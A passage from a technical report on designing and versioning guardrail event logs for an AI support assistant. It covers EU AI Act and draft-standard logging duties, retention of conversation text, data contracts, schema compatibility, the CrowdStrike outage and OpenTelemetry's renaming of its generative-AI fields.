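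The words "under their control" matter if a company buys its guardrail as a service, because the scores may exist only on the vendor's machines. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use that agreement to obtain raw scores and notice of new detector versions.

The law also requires some documents to outlast the logs. Under Article 18, a provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A deployer would have trouble interpreting log entries marked `policy_version: 14` without a copy of that policy.

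*Record-Keeping*, from appliedAI Institute, recommends meeting much of Article 12 with an inference log, which records each use of the model together with its metadata. It also recommends recording identifiers for the datasets and for the run that produced the model. The shop could follow this second recommendation without enlarging every log record by keeping a separate register that links each `model_version` to its training run.

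None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) sets the start date at December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A system put on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design stays the same.

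One change also applies to systems that aren't high-risk. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited providers from offering AI systems without adequate safeguards if those systems can foreseeably generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A recital, an explanatory passage that isn't binding by itself, lists runtime prompt guardrails among the possible safeguards, which should reduce the risk "demonstrably". It also mentions methods for tracking and reporting misuse in compliance with privacy law. The recital doesn't require a particular log, but a provider without a log would struggle to show that its guardrail works.

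### What ISO/IEC 24970 specifies

The AI Act specifies what a log record should contain only for biometric systems. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is in preparation. Its 2025 draft, whose opening clauses appear in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, says a log entry typically combines metadata with content and may include a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, the data themselves and a severity level.

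The draft requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable where risk management calls for it and the technology allows it. It recommends ISO 8601 timestamps, which the shop's records already use. The technical documentation has to explain how the company chose which events to log, justify any limits due to privacy, describe what happens if the log runs out of space, and specify the log's data structures. If a company follows the draft, its schema would become part of the documentation that the AI Act requires it to keep for ten years.

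The rest of the draft covers triggers, contents and storage. According to the summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight can each trigger an entry. Entries include error codes, severity, fallback steps and escalation, and user identifiers where privacy permits. An annex offers a sample data structure that companies can adapt, but the standard imposes no fixed schema.

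ISO/IEC 24970 gives a team a checklist for its own record but lets the team choose the names, values and definitions, so two companies could both follow the standard and produce logs that cannot be read with a single query. The introduction supports flexibility on the grounds that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", which is also a good reason to include an extension area in the record.

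The standard appears to be close to publication. National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on June 5 that the text had reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, still listed the European version as a final draft in mid-November. StandICT.eu's undated catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists the international version at the same stage. DIN's title already attaches the year 2026 to the international text, so anyone citing the standard should check ISO's catalogue first.

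Publication alone would not give the standard legal weight under the AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised European standard can receive a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirements unless shown otherwise. The presumption applies only after the European Commission has reviewed the standard and the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

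prEN 18229-1 is the European standard designed for that role in logging. According to Smith, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation and the European one links it to the law. The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, excerpted in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, makes ISO/IEC 24970 a normative reference, so some or all of the international text would count among the European standard's requirements.

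The European draft is also stricter in places. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs enough of the system's behaviour to check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without version fields would not allow the first check. If a harm would be irreversible, the draft requires the company to keep logs until someone could identify the harm and trace its source, which may take much longer than six months. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a detector that should have run and didn't is an event. This supports recording `timed_out` instead of leaving the entry out.

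The AI Act standards are behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). But the draft of prEN 18229-1 went out for comment only on May 28, 2026, and iTeh's catalogue lists its publication date as May 30, 2027, and that of the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 as June 14, 2027. If both dates hold, companies will have about six months between publication and the first legal deadline, and the Commission must also complete its review in that time. A team that designs its log now can use the drafts as a guide but should expect to revise some fields.

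### How much of the conversation to keep

Investigators want the full text of every prompt and reply so that they can see what happened, judge whether the guardrail was right, and run a new detector on old traffic. But conversations with a shop contain names, addresses and sometimes medical or financial details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and to delete or anonymise the data once they are no longer necessary for it. The two draft logging standards also address privacy and de-identification, which means altering data so that they no longer identify anyone.

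The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but Article 12 expressly requires input data only for biometric systems, and then only the input that led to a match. For other systems, a company must decide whether the input text is necessary for tracing risks. If it is, the company needs a justification that will also satisfy a data protection authority.

The shop can choose among several ways of storing the text, or combine them:

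| Method | What an investigator can still do | What the investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full text in the log | Read it, rejudge it, run new detectors | Nothing, but everyone with access to the log can read it too |
| Reference to a separate store | The same, with permission | Time, and everything once the store deletes the text |
| Redacted text | Follow the conversation | The details that may have caused the incident |
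| Hash | Check whether a text from elsewhere is identical | The wording, and any chance to rejudge it |
| Short retention | Anything, for a few weeks | Cases that surface later |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards. If a customer sends in a copy of a harmful reply, the investigator can hash it and confirm that the assistant produced it, but the copy must be exact because even one extra space changes the code.

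Hashes also protect short texts poorly. A five-digit order number has only 100,000 possible values, so anyone with the log could hash them all in under a second and see which one matches. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as no one leaks the key. If the shop changes the key each month, investigators will need the old keys to match texts across months.

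Redaction causes particular trouble in privacy cases. The redacted reply about order 58213 might read "[NAME] lives at [ADDRESS]", and a reviewer couldn't tell whether the address belonged to the customer or to a stranger. Numbered placeholders, such as "[PERSON 2]", preserve that distinction. The `span` field in the record refers to positions in the original text, so the redaction program also has to save a way to convert them to positions in the redacted text.

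A worse problem is that the redaction program is also a detector. If it uses the same model as the guardrail, it will tend to miss the same things. If the guardrail missed an address and it reached the wrong customer, the address would then also stay readable in the supposedly redacted log.

For most systems, it seems best to store a reference to the text, like `content_ref` in the shop's record. The shop already stores the text separately, so it can delete the text earlier than the record and remove one customer's conversations on request without changing the counts. The rest of the record may still be personal data, because `request_id` can be traced to a customer for as long as the shop keeps the link between them. Outside investigators need separate arrangements. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage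 and later deletion.

How long to keep the text depends on which cases the shop is willing to lose. Keeping everything for six months would mean storing the text of about 180 million requests. Keeping only the 12,500 daily interventions would reduce that to 2.25 million, but it would discard every harmful reply the guardrail missed, and those are the most likely to become incidents.

As a compromise, the shop could keep all text for 30 days, then keep only the interventions and a random 1% of allowed requests until six months have passed. It would then store about 33 million requests, less than a fifth of the full amount. The sample would let the shop estimate how often the guardrail misses something and test new detectors on older traffic. If a complaint arrived within 30 days, staff could set the conversation aside before the deletion date.

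If someone complained on day 45 about a reply that the guardrail had allowed, there is a 99% chance that the text would be gone. The investigator would still have the score, the detector and policy versions, and the links to earlier steps. If the personal-data detector had scored the reply at 0.78 under a threshold of 0.80, the investigator could see that it was a near miss. If the score were 0.03, the investigator would know that the detector had found almost nothing, but couldn't check whether it had missed an address or whether the complaint was mistaken.

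## Agreeing on the schema and checking changes before release

The shop's second log format has separate fields for the policy result and the intervention, but a developer could still rename either field without telling the people who read the log. A data contract sets out what the producer promises its consumers. Software can check each proposed change against the contract before release, although it is much better at checking names, types and values than meanings.

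### What a data contract contains

Software teams have long published specifications for the interfaces between their programs. Tables and logs seldom had specifications, because their owners regarded them as internal even when other departments had built reports on them. The term "data contract", meaning an agreement on such a specification, became common after 2021, when Andrew Jones described how GoCardless, a British payments company, used these contracts. PayPal published its own template in 2023, which grew into the Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS).

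Bitol, a Linux Foundation project, now maintains the standard. Bitol's *Open Standards for Product-Oriented Data Engineering & Management* lists 3.2.0 as the current version. A contract is a YAML text file that both people and programs can read. It covers the data's schema and meaning, quality rules, service levels, owners and access. Teams keep the file in version control with their code, so reviewers see changes to definitions the same way they see changes to code.

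This is a shortened contract for the shop's log:

```yaml
apiVersion: v3.2.0
kind: DataContract
id: support-guardrail-events
version: 2.0.0
status: active
description:
  purpose: Dashboards, alarms and investigations for the support assistant
  limitations: An intervention is not proof of an attack
team:
  name: guardrail-team
  members:
    - username: guardrails@shop.example
      role: owner
schema:
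  - name: guardrail_events
    physicalType: table
    properties:
      - name: event_id
        logicalType: string
        required: true
        unique: true
      - name: policy_result
        logicalType: string
        required: true
        description: Verdict under policy_version, before any action
        quality:
          - metric: invalidValues
            arguments:
              validValues: [violation, no_violation, not_evaluated]
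            mustBe: 0
          - type: sql
            description: Percentage of records without a verdict
            query: >
              SELECT 100.0 * SUM(CASE WHEN policy_result = 'not_evaluated'
              THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) / COUNT(*) FROM guardrail_events
            mustBeLessThan: 1
      - name: intervention
        logicalType: string
        required: true
        description: >
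          What the system did. New values may appear without notice.
          Count an unknown value as an intervention, never as none.
      - name: latency_ms
        logicalType: integer
        description: Time taken by all checks, in milliseconds
        logicalTypeOptions:
          minimum: 0
slaProperties:
  - property: retention
    value: 184
    unit: d
customProperties:
  - property: changeNoticeDays
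    value: 30
```

`policy_result` is a closed enumeration, so any value outside the list of three breaks the contract. `intervention` is open, and its description includes a rule for counting values that consumers don't recognise. A chart that followed this rule would have included the 4,000 daily rewrites from the first day. The SQL rule requires fewer than 1% of requests, or 10,000 a day, to lack a verdict. A detector that keeps timing out would therefore break the contract, even though each of its records is valid.

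The notice period is a custom property because the standard seems to have no field for it. *Supported ODCS Attributes*, a guide from the data-software company Actian to the parts of version 3.1 that its product supports, lists 13 service-level properties, including retention and time to repair, but none covers notice of a change. The shop's contract requires 30 days' notice before removing, renaming or redefining a field.

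Version 3.2 also has an optional `context` block for plain-language instructions and constraints to AI agents that query the data, according to *ODCS v3.2 and ODPS v1.1*, a preview of the release. For example, a constraint could forbid an agent to answer with the number of guardrail blocks when a manager asks how many attacks the shop had last week.

### Which side upgrades first

A changed schema is compatible with an earlier one if software built for one can read records written under the other. Confluent, a company that sells software based on Kafka, distinguishes three main modes:

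| Mode | Guarantee | Who upgrades first |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | New readers can read old records | Consumers |
| Forward | Old readers can read new records | Producers |
| Full | Both | Either |

Some companies make this order mandatory. For example, adidas' *API Guidelines* require teams that use backward compatibility to upgrade consumers before producing any new data.

Backward compatibility works well if the producer knows every consumer and can wait for all of them to upgrade. That is rarely possible with a safety log. A compliance officer may have built a spreadsheet on it two years ago, or an outside vendor may receive a nightly export. These consumers won't upgrade before a release they don't know about, so old software must still be able to read the new records. Even known consumers can end up on a different version from the producer. *Proto Best Practices*, guidance for Google's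 Protocol Buffers data format, warns that clients and servers never update at exactly the same time, and that either may return to an earlier version.

Forward compatibility alone doesn't suit a safety log either. Confluent tells teams in this mode to make old data unavailable before consumers upgrade, because the upgraded consumers may fail to read it. The shop can't do that, since its investigators need six months of old records. This leaves full compatibility, under which a team can add or remove only optional fields.

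Old archives need a further check because Confluent's software, by default, compares a new schema only with the latest one. Suppose version 2.0 of the shop's schema has no field for the channel a customer used. Version 2.1 adds `channel` with the default `unknown`, and version 2.2 drops the default because every new record now includes the field.

Each step passes a backward check. A 2.1 reader fills in `unknown` for 2.0 records, and every 2.1 record contains the field that a 2.2 reader needs. But a 2.2 reader fails on a 2.0 record from June because it has no value to fill in for the missing field. An investigator might not discover this until November, after a complaint about a June conversation. A transitive check compares each new schema with all earlier ones, so it would have rejected version 2.2. The best setting for the core of a safety log is therefore `FULL_TRANSITIVE`, which requires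 compatibility in both directions with every registered version.

### What three formats do with common changes

The exact rules depend on the format. In Avro, a format from the Apache Software Foundation, a reader compares its own schema with the one used to write the data. Protocol Buffers is a compact binary format that identifies fields by number. JSON Schema describes which JSON documents are valid. The table combines Confluent's rules with those in Protocol Buffers' *Language Guide (editions)*.

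| Change | Avro | Protocol Buffers | JSON Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an optional field | Safe both ways if it has a default | Safe both ways; old readers ignore it | Depends on whether the schema allows unlisted fields |
| Remove an optional field | Safe both ways if it had a default, which old readers fill in | Safe both ways; old readers see a default | Depends on whether the schema allows unlisted fields |
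| Rename a field | Counts as a removal and an addition, unless the new schema lists the old name as an alias | No effect on binary data; breaks JSON data | Counts as a removal and an addition |
| Add an enumeration value | Old readers use their default value, or fail without one | Old readers keep the number or see a default, depending on the language | Old validators reject the new value |
| Widen a type | New readers cope; old readers fail | Both cope, but old readers cut off large numbers | New validators cope; old ones reject values outside the narrower type |
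| Change a meaning | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

JSON Schema is the least intuitive of the three. If a schema forbids unlisted fields, old validators reject records with an added field, so adding a field is only backward compatible. If the schema allows unlisted fields, old validators accept the added field, but Confluent's strict policy treats the change as only forward compatible because an old record could already contain an unlisted field with the same name and a different type. Confluent's lenient policy accepts the addition in both directions.

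Compatibility in this sense means only that a reader can load the record. Suppose the shop uses Avro, gives `intervention` the default value `none`, and later renames the field to `action_taken`, also with a default. The check treats this as removing one optional field and adding another, and both changes pass in full mode. A dashboard still using the old schema then fills in `none` for all 1,000,000 requests because the new records have no `intervention` field. The chart of interventions drops to zero even though every software check passed.

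A default of `unknown` would be safer. The old dashboard would still be wrong, but someone would notice that it showed 1,000,000 requests with an unknown intervention.

The same choice matters when a schema gains a new enumeration value. Avro readers used to fail on any value missing from their own schema. *Use default to allow old readers to specify default enum value*, an improvement completed in Avro 1.9.0, let them substitute a default. If that default is `none`, an old reader will count each rewrite as a request that passed without intervention.

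Avro libraries may not follow the rule. Apache Avro's *Using enum with default symbol, cannot parse future value* reports that the Python library failed on a new value even though the schema had a default. yurybubnov, a contributor to the project, found that the Java library applied the default only when it had both the writer's and the reader's schema. A team should therefore test a new value with the libraries its consumers run.

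In Protocol Buffers, the shop could define the field like this:

```proto
enum Intervention {
  INTERVENTION_UNSPECIFIED = 0;
  INTERVENTION_NONE = 1;
  INTERVENTION_BLOCK = 2;
  INTERVENTION_REWRITE = 3;
}
```

Languages with open enumerations, such as C++ and Go, keep an unknown value as its number. Languages with closed enumerations, such as Java, use a special "unrecognised" case and let the programmer retrieve the number. Some older readers treat the field as unset and return the enumeration's first value, so that value should have no meaning of its own. If `INTERVENTION_NONE` were number 0, those readers would misreport every new type of intervention as none.

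New values go at the end of the list, each with a new number. When the shop retires a value, it should reserve the old number so that nobody can reuse it. The Protocol Buffers documentation recommends this because records with the old number may still exist in a log.

### From proposal to release

The shop checks a change to its log in five steps.

1. **List the consumers.** The guardrail team records every dashboard, alarm, scheduled report and export that reads the log, along with its owner and the fields it uses. The database's query history will reveal some that nobody registered. A history of 30 days would miss a quarterly report, so the team should search at least a year if the database keeps one.

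2. **Submit the new schema to a registry.** A schema registry is a service that stores each version of a schema and compares a proposed version with earlier ones before accepting it. If the change has to be incompatible, Confluent recommends either upgrading every producer and consumer together or starting a new stream of records and moving consumers to it. Most teams will prefer a gradual move, often with dual emission, which means writing the old and new forms side by side.

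3. **Run automatic checks on the code.** These run whenever a developer proposes a change, and they should stop the release if they fail. Buf's *Rules and categories* describes a set of such checks for Protocol Buffers. One of its examples is a retired enumeration value whose removal leaves the binary data readable but prevents any code that mentions it from compiling. The shop should also start the new guardrail in a test environment and compare the records it writes with the contract.

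4. **Replay records through the real queries.** The team runs each dashboard query and alarm rule on records in the old and the new form, then compares the results. This step is the one most likely to expose a silent failure.

5. **Ask the owners to sign off.** The owner of each alarm and report sees the two results and either accepts the difference or changes the query.

The choice of records for the replay matters. Before the shop introduced rewriting, its stored records contained only `allow` and `block`. If the team had replayed those alone, the old chart would have returned 12,000 blocks as usual, and the test would have passed. The team also needs records from the new guardrail. It could run that guardrail on a tenth of live traffic without enforcing its decisions, and then compare both guardrails on the same 100,000 requests:

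| Result for the same 100,000 requests | Old guardrail | New guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Old chart's count of `block` | 1,200 | 700 |
| All interventions | 1,200 | 1,250 |

The chart's owner would see that the query misses 550 interventions. The alarm's owner would see the same gap and could count every intervention instead of only blocks. The new average is 521 interventions an hour, so a threshold of 781 would keep the old margin of 1.5 times the average.

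### Changes of meaning

None of the automatic checks would fail if the shop extended `privacy` to cover customers' own addresses. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), the current draft of the standard, requires validation rules to accept or reject a document based only on the schema and the document itself. If a policy change leaves both the same, the validator must return the same result.

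Software can catch some unit changes if the schema contains the unit. Confluent offers a policy, `LOGICAL`, for changes that pass the ordinary checks but corrupt data when certain database tools read it. In Avro, for example, a developer can change a date into a timestamp in milliseconds. A program reading the data then treats 19,723, the day number of January 1, 2024, as milliseconds and places the event about 20 seconds after the start of 1970. `LOGICAL` rejects this change, but it can't detect a change of unit in `latency_ms`, because that unit appears only in the field's name and description. If a new guardrail recorded seconds, the contract's integer type would catch a value of 0.083, but if the guardrail rounded that value to 0, it would pass.

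About a third of the data incompatibilities in Zhang and colleagues' study of upgrade failures concerned the data's meaning, so even perfect format checks would have missed them. The share may be higher for safety logs, because the policies behind them change often.

The shop can catch some inconsistencies before release by running every new policy or detector version on 500 stored texts, each labeled with the category and policy result that reviewers agreed on. In one text, a reply repeats the customer's own address, and reviewers marked it `no_violation`. If the new guardrail marks it `privacy`, the test fails, and someone has to decide whether this is a mistake or a new definition. If it is a new definition, the team updates the description in the contract and notifies consumers.

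This test covers only differences that appear in the 500 texts, so with every new `policy_version` or `detector_version`, someone should also ask the guardrail team whether any category now includes something it used to exclude, or the reverse. The team may answer wrongly, but format checks can't detect this kind of change.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, an update to it crashed Windows machines around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to two parts of the software that used different numbers of fields for the same record.

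CrowdStrike can send out new detection rules without changing its security software. Each rule follows a template that lists the fields it can examine. In February 2024 the company added a template for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template listed 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20.

CrowdStrike's tests of the template did not expose the mismatch. In all 12 of the fixed automated test cases, the rule for the 21st field was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never needed to look up the missing value. The template also passed a stress test, and the first rules released to customers also had a wildcard there and caused no trouble.

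On July 19 the company released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. Before the release, a validator had compared the rules with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and approved them. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20 and crashed Windows. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by July 29.

Comparing the two counts when developers build the program is the simplest check that would have caught the fault, and it would have done so in February, five months before the outage. CrowdStrike wrote this check on the day of the crash, put it into production eight days later, and used it to confirm that no other template had the same fault. A test with a specific value in each field would also have exposed the mismatch, and the company now requires one for every template.

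Two of CrowdStrike's other fixes would have limited the damage. The program now checks the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike also sends new rules to a small group of machines first and monitors the effect before sending them to more.

The validator approved the rules after comparing them with a written definition, much as a contract check would, but the definition was wrong about what the program supplied. The shop would have the same problem if its data contract listed a field that the guardrail never wrote, so the third step of its procedure includes records from the running guardrail.

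A safety log would probably fail less visibly. Suppose the shop's contract promises a `decided_by` field, but the guardrail leaves it out and no chart uses it. If someone builds an alarm months later for decisions made by people, the alarm would count zero every hour and never go off.

### The case against contracts

Contracts take work to write and maintain. If one engineer writes the log and also owns its only dashboard, testing the dashboard's query catches most of the same problems with less effort. A contract takes more work when more owners have to approve each change, but having more owners also makes it more likely that one of them would get a wrong number without it. A contract is probably worth the effort once an alarm or a legally required report depends on a log that another team writes.

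There is little evidence on how much contracts help. Bitol reports that the number of organisations using its standards rose from 9 to 114 in the fourteen months to May 2026. It also cites a survey by the research firm BARC in which 61% of organisations reported using data contracts. Both figures measure adoption, and the first comes from the project that promotes the standards. Neither compares the number of failures with and without contracts.

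A second objection is that many contracts are written but never enforced. One file can drive checks both before release and while the system runs, as Bitol advertises, only if a team connects it to software that reads all of it. Actian's product, for example, supports only part of the standard, and its documentation lists the owning team, the top-level custom properties and the minimum value for a number as unsupported. If the shop loaded its contract there, the product would not use the owner, the notice period or the rule against negative latencies.

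Each promise therefore needs a named check or a named person to enforce it. For example, the release software could enforce the notice period by blocking the removal of a field until 30 days after the announcement. The software should also block any release that breaks the contract. If a live record breaks the contract, the software should keep it and set it aside for review, because it may be the only evidence of an intervention.

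The most serious objection is that contracts can delay safety fixes. If customers discover a phrase that makes the assistant promise refunds the shop doesn't owe, the guardrail team can't wait 30 days to block it.

Most urgent fixes don't need a schema change. The team can add a rule under an existing category, use `block` as the intervention and publish it as a new policy version. The contract allows this without notice. If the fix needs a new kind of intervention, the team can record it in the open `intervention` field. If it needs a new field, the team can put it in `extensions` temporarily.

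The shop has an emergency route for the remaining cases. It skips the 30-day wait and the advance sign-off but keeps the automatic checks, which take minutes. A second engineer approves the change, and the new guardrail first handles 1% of traffic for ten minutes. Consumers receive a message on release. Within five working days, the team either takes the change through the ordinary procedure or withdraws it.

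The message matters even if the schema stays the same. If the new rule blocks 300 requests an hour, the average rises from 521 to 821 interventions an hour, above the alarm's threshold of 781. The engineer on call needs to know that the fix is setting off the alarm.

CrowdStrike's experience supports keeping the checks. The company had built its channel for detection rules to respond quickly to new attacks, and the faulty rule went out through that channel. Since the outage, the company has tested every new rule before releasing it in stages.

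The route should also exclude schema changes that are hard to undo. Confluent lets a developer force a schema past the `LOGICAL` checks, but after a forced change from milliseconds to microseconds, the registry will also reject a change back to milliseconds. In a transitive mode, developers also have to force every later version that keeps microseconds.

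## Renaming or retiring a field

The shop adds a second AI system, an agent that handles returns. The agent's log records interventions in a field named `action_taken`, and the shop wants one query to cover both logs. If the guardrail team renamed `intervention` in one release, the alarm that calls an engineer at 781 interventions an hour would count zero and not go off.

The team writes both the old and new fields for a while, then removes the old one once nobody reads it. The team has to pass an exit test after each step before starting the next.

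| Step | What the team does | Exit test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add | Adds `action_taken` to the schema as an optional field with the default `unknown` | The registry accepts the schema, and existing queries return the same results as before |
| 2. Write both | Writes the same value to `intervention` and `action_taken` | For 14 days, every new record has both fields and the values always match |
| 3. Move consumers | Has each owner switch to the new field | Old and new queries give the same counts for the same week, and each alarm goes off in a test |
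| 4. Measure remaining reads | Searches query histories and exports for the old field | Nobody reads it for 30 days, and owners of less frequent reports have run them on the new field |
| 5. Stop writing | Removes `intervention` from new records | No new record contains it, and counts from `action_taken` stay at their usual level |
| 6. Reserve the name | Blocks any future schema that uses `intervention` again | None, because the reservation is permanent |

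The test in step 2 is meant to find producers the team forgot. Suppose one server with 2% of the traffic still runs an old release and writes only `intervention`. A chart based on `action_taken` would miss about 250 of the day's 12,500 interventions, too few for anyone to notice. Counting the records that have only one of the fields would reveal the server on the first day.

A field without a replacement goes through the same procedure from step 3, except that consumers have to stop using it instead of switching.

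### Finding the last readers

Searching the query history for a field's name misses queries that select every column, and it can't show what an outside vendor does with a nightly export. Engineers sometimes find these uses by removing the field and waiting for complaints, but an alarm that reads the missing field will fail without alerting anyone.

Before step 5, the shop can find alarms and charts that still use the old field by having the guardrail write `moved_to_action_taken` there for one announced hour. The data contract requires consumers to count an unknown value as an intervention, so an alarm still using the old field would count about 41,700 interventions in that hour and go off. A chart that looks for one exact value, such as `rewrite`, would drop to zero, so someone has to check those charts during the hour.

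The contract lists `intervention` as required, so old readers still expect it. Removing it breaks forward compatibility, and therefore full compatibility. The shop announces the removal 30 days ahead and publishes it as version 3.0.0. The earlier steps make it unlikely that anyone still depends on the field, but the change remains incompatible.

Old records remain a problem after the removal. The shop keeps records for 184 days and plans to write both fields for 90. On the day it stops writing `intervention`, the oldest 94 days of the log will therefore contain only that field. An investigator searching the whole log needs a query that reads both:

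```sql
SELECT COALESCE(NULLIF(action_taken, 'unknown'), intervention) AS action,
       COUNT(*)
FROM guardrail_events
GROUP BY 1
```

`COALESCE` returns the first value that isn't null. Some readers fill in the default `unknown` when an old record lacks the new field, so `NULLIF` is needed to convert that default to null. Otherwise, the query would return `unknown` instead of the value in `intervention`.

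A retired field's name must stay reserved even after the old records are gone, because saved queries can remain for years. Suppose a developer later reuses the name `intervention` for a field that holds `yes` if a member of staff joined the chat and `no` otherwise. A forgotten query that counts every value except `none` would then count all 1,000,000 requests.

### The cost of writing both

Dual emission adds little storage if only the changed fields appear twice. Suppose the shop renames five fields at once, and the second copies add 120 bytes to each record, making it roughly an eighth larger. At 1,000,000 records a day, this adds 120 MB a day, or 10.8 GB over 90 days.

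Some changes can't fit in one record because the old and new formats have different structures, so the producer has to write two complete events for each request. This uses more storage, perhaps 90 GB over the same period, but the larger risk is counting requests twice.

With two events per request, the shop's log would show 25,000 interventions a day instead of 12,500. The hourly average would rise from 521 to 1,042, and the alarm would go off in an ordinary hour. The intervention rate would stay at 1.25%, because the number of records would double too, so anyone who checked only the rate would find nothing wrong.

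An engineer might respond by raising the alarm's threshold to 1,563, which is 1.5 times the new average. Once the old events stopped, interventions would have to triple before the alarm went off. A partial rollout is harder to recognise. If a tenth of the traffic produced duplicate events, the count would rise to 13,750, which could be mistaken for a small increase in attacks.

It is safest to send the new events to a separate stream, so that each consumer reads one stream or the other. If the old and new versions of an event have to share a log, they should carry the same `event_id` so that queries can count distinct identifiers. Filtering on `schema_version` also works, but only if every query applies the filter.

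### How OpenTelemetry renamed its AI fields

Unlike the shop, OpenTelemetry can't find most of its producers and consumers, because other organisations build the names it publishes into their own software. Its conventions for generative AI show what happens to a rename when nobody controls the whole changeover.

Version 1.37, from mid-2025, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Both identify the company or service that provides the model, such as `openai`. OpenTelemetry's list of these fields, *Gen AI*, still includes the old name with a note giving its replacement, as in the shop's sixth step.

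The list also shows that the value for xAI changed from `xai` under the old field name to `x_ai` under the new one. If an engineer changed only the field name in a filter, the filter would find no calls to xAI's models. Software also uses the field to determine which provider-specific fields to expect, so a wrong value can affect more than one chart.

The same release changed how libraries record conversations. Greptime explains that libraries used to write a separate event for each message, which made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.37 replaced those events with three fields, for the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages. A library can attach the fields to the record of the model call or put them in a single new event.

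This changes the structure of the log as well as the field names, so investigators have to rewrite their searches. A search for one event per message will find nothing in the new format, and its replacement has to look inside a list. To support both formats, a producer would have to write both the old events and the new fields. This would store customers' messages twice, so a request to delete a conversation would have to cover both copies.

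In June 2026, version 1.42.0 of the main OpenTelemetry conventions moved all the AI definitions to a separate repository, according to *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), a newsletter from Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The main repository keeps deprecated stubs that point to the new location. The group responsible for AI fields can now publish changes without waiting for the main conventions. Datadog reports that the main conventions reached version 1.43.0 in July.

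The new repository still had no official release in August, so the AI fields had no current version number of their own. Their "Development" status means that their names and structures may change. "OpenTelemetry 1.43" wouldn't identify a set of AI fields in the shop's data contract, so the contract should specify a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the new repository.

Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the main repository marks the definitions as deprecated only because they moved. An automatic check that rejects every name deprecated there could reject `gen_ai.provider.name` along with the field it replaced.

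### The opt-in setting

Most developers install an instrumentation library to write these fields for them. An instrumentation library is code that produces telemetry for another program, such as the software that calls a model. A new version of the library could rename fields in thousands of logs at once.

To prevent this, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing libraries that follow version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old output by default. A developer can request the new names by setting the environment variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. For example, OpenTelemetry's library for calls to OpenAI's models follows version 1.30 unless a developer changes the setting.

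The rule protects a dashboard from an unexpected rename, but the setting turns off the old names when it turns on the new ones, so the two are never emitted together. The setting also selects the latest version that the library supports, and the documentation for the OpenAI library warns of further breaking changes. A team that opts in should pin the library's version and treat every upgrade as a possible schema change.

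Libraries first released after version 1.37 may use the new names from the start, so a company with several services can easily have both old and new names in one log. OpenTelemetry's own libraries also switched at different times. In mid-2026, a code change to its Anthropic library replaced the old provider field with the new one in a single step, according to OpenTelemetry's records.

A team that needs both names usually has to produce the second one itself, either in the application or in the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives, modifies and forwards telemetry. *Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions*, a 2026 proposal for the AI module of the website software Drupal, would do this in the application. The module would write the standard names alongside its own without requiring any configuration, and its developers plan to remove the old names in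 the 2.0 series. A target release for the removal makes it less likely that the module will emit both names indefinitely.

### What the libraries actually write

At the Observability Summit in May 2026, Zach Groves, an engineer at Datadog, compared the libraries that developers use to record AI calls. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, found that products described as compatible with OpenTelemetry wrote quite different fields:

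| Output | Libraries |
|---|---|
| Old names by default, new names on request | OpenTelemetry's Python libraries |
| New names | Pydantic AI, AWS Strands, Microsoft Agent Framework |
| New names, with some incorrect values | OpenLIT |
| Old and new provider names together | LiteLLM, after opting in |
| New names for some providers, with the library's earlier names alongside | OpenLLMetry |
| Some standard names, with older message formats | AgentOps, Langtrace |
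| Mainly the library's own names | Vercel AI SDK, OpenInference, Langfuse |
| Correct names, but every value stored as text | Spring AI |

Suppose the shop's assistant makes one call to an OpenAI model for each request. It sends 600,000 calls a day through OpenTelemetry's Python library with the default setting, 300,000 through Pydantic AI and 100,000 through LiteLLM with the new names switched on. The number of calls on a chart then depends on the query:

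| Query for `openai` | Calls found |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.provider.name` only | 400,000 |
| `gen_ai.system` only | 700,000 |
| Results of those two queries added together | 1,100,000 |
| Records in which either field matches | 1,000,000 |

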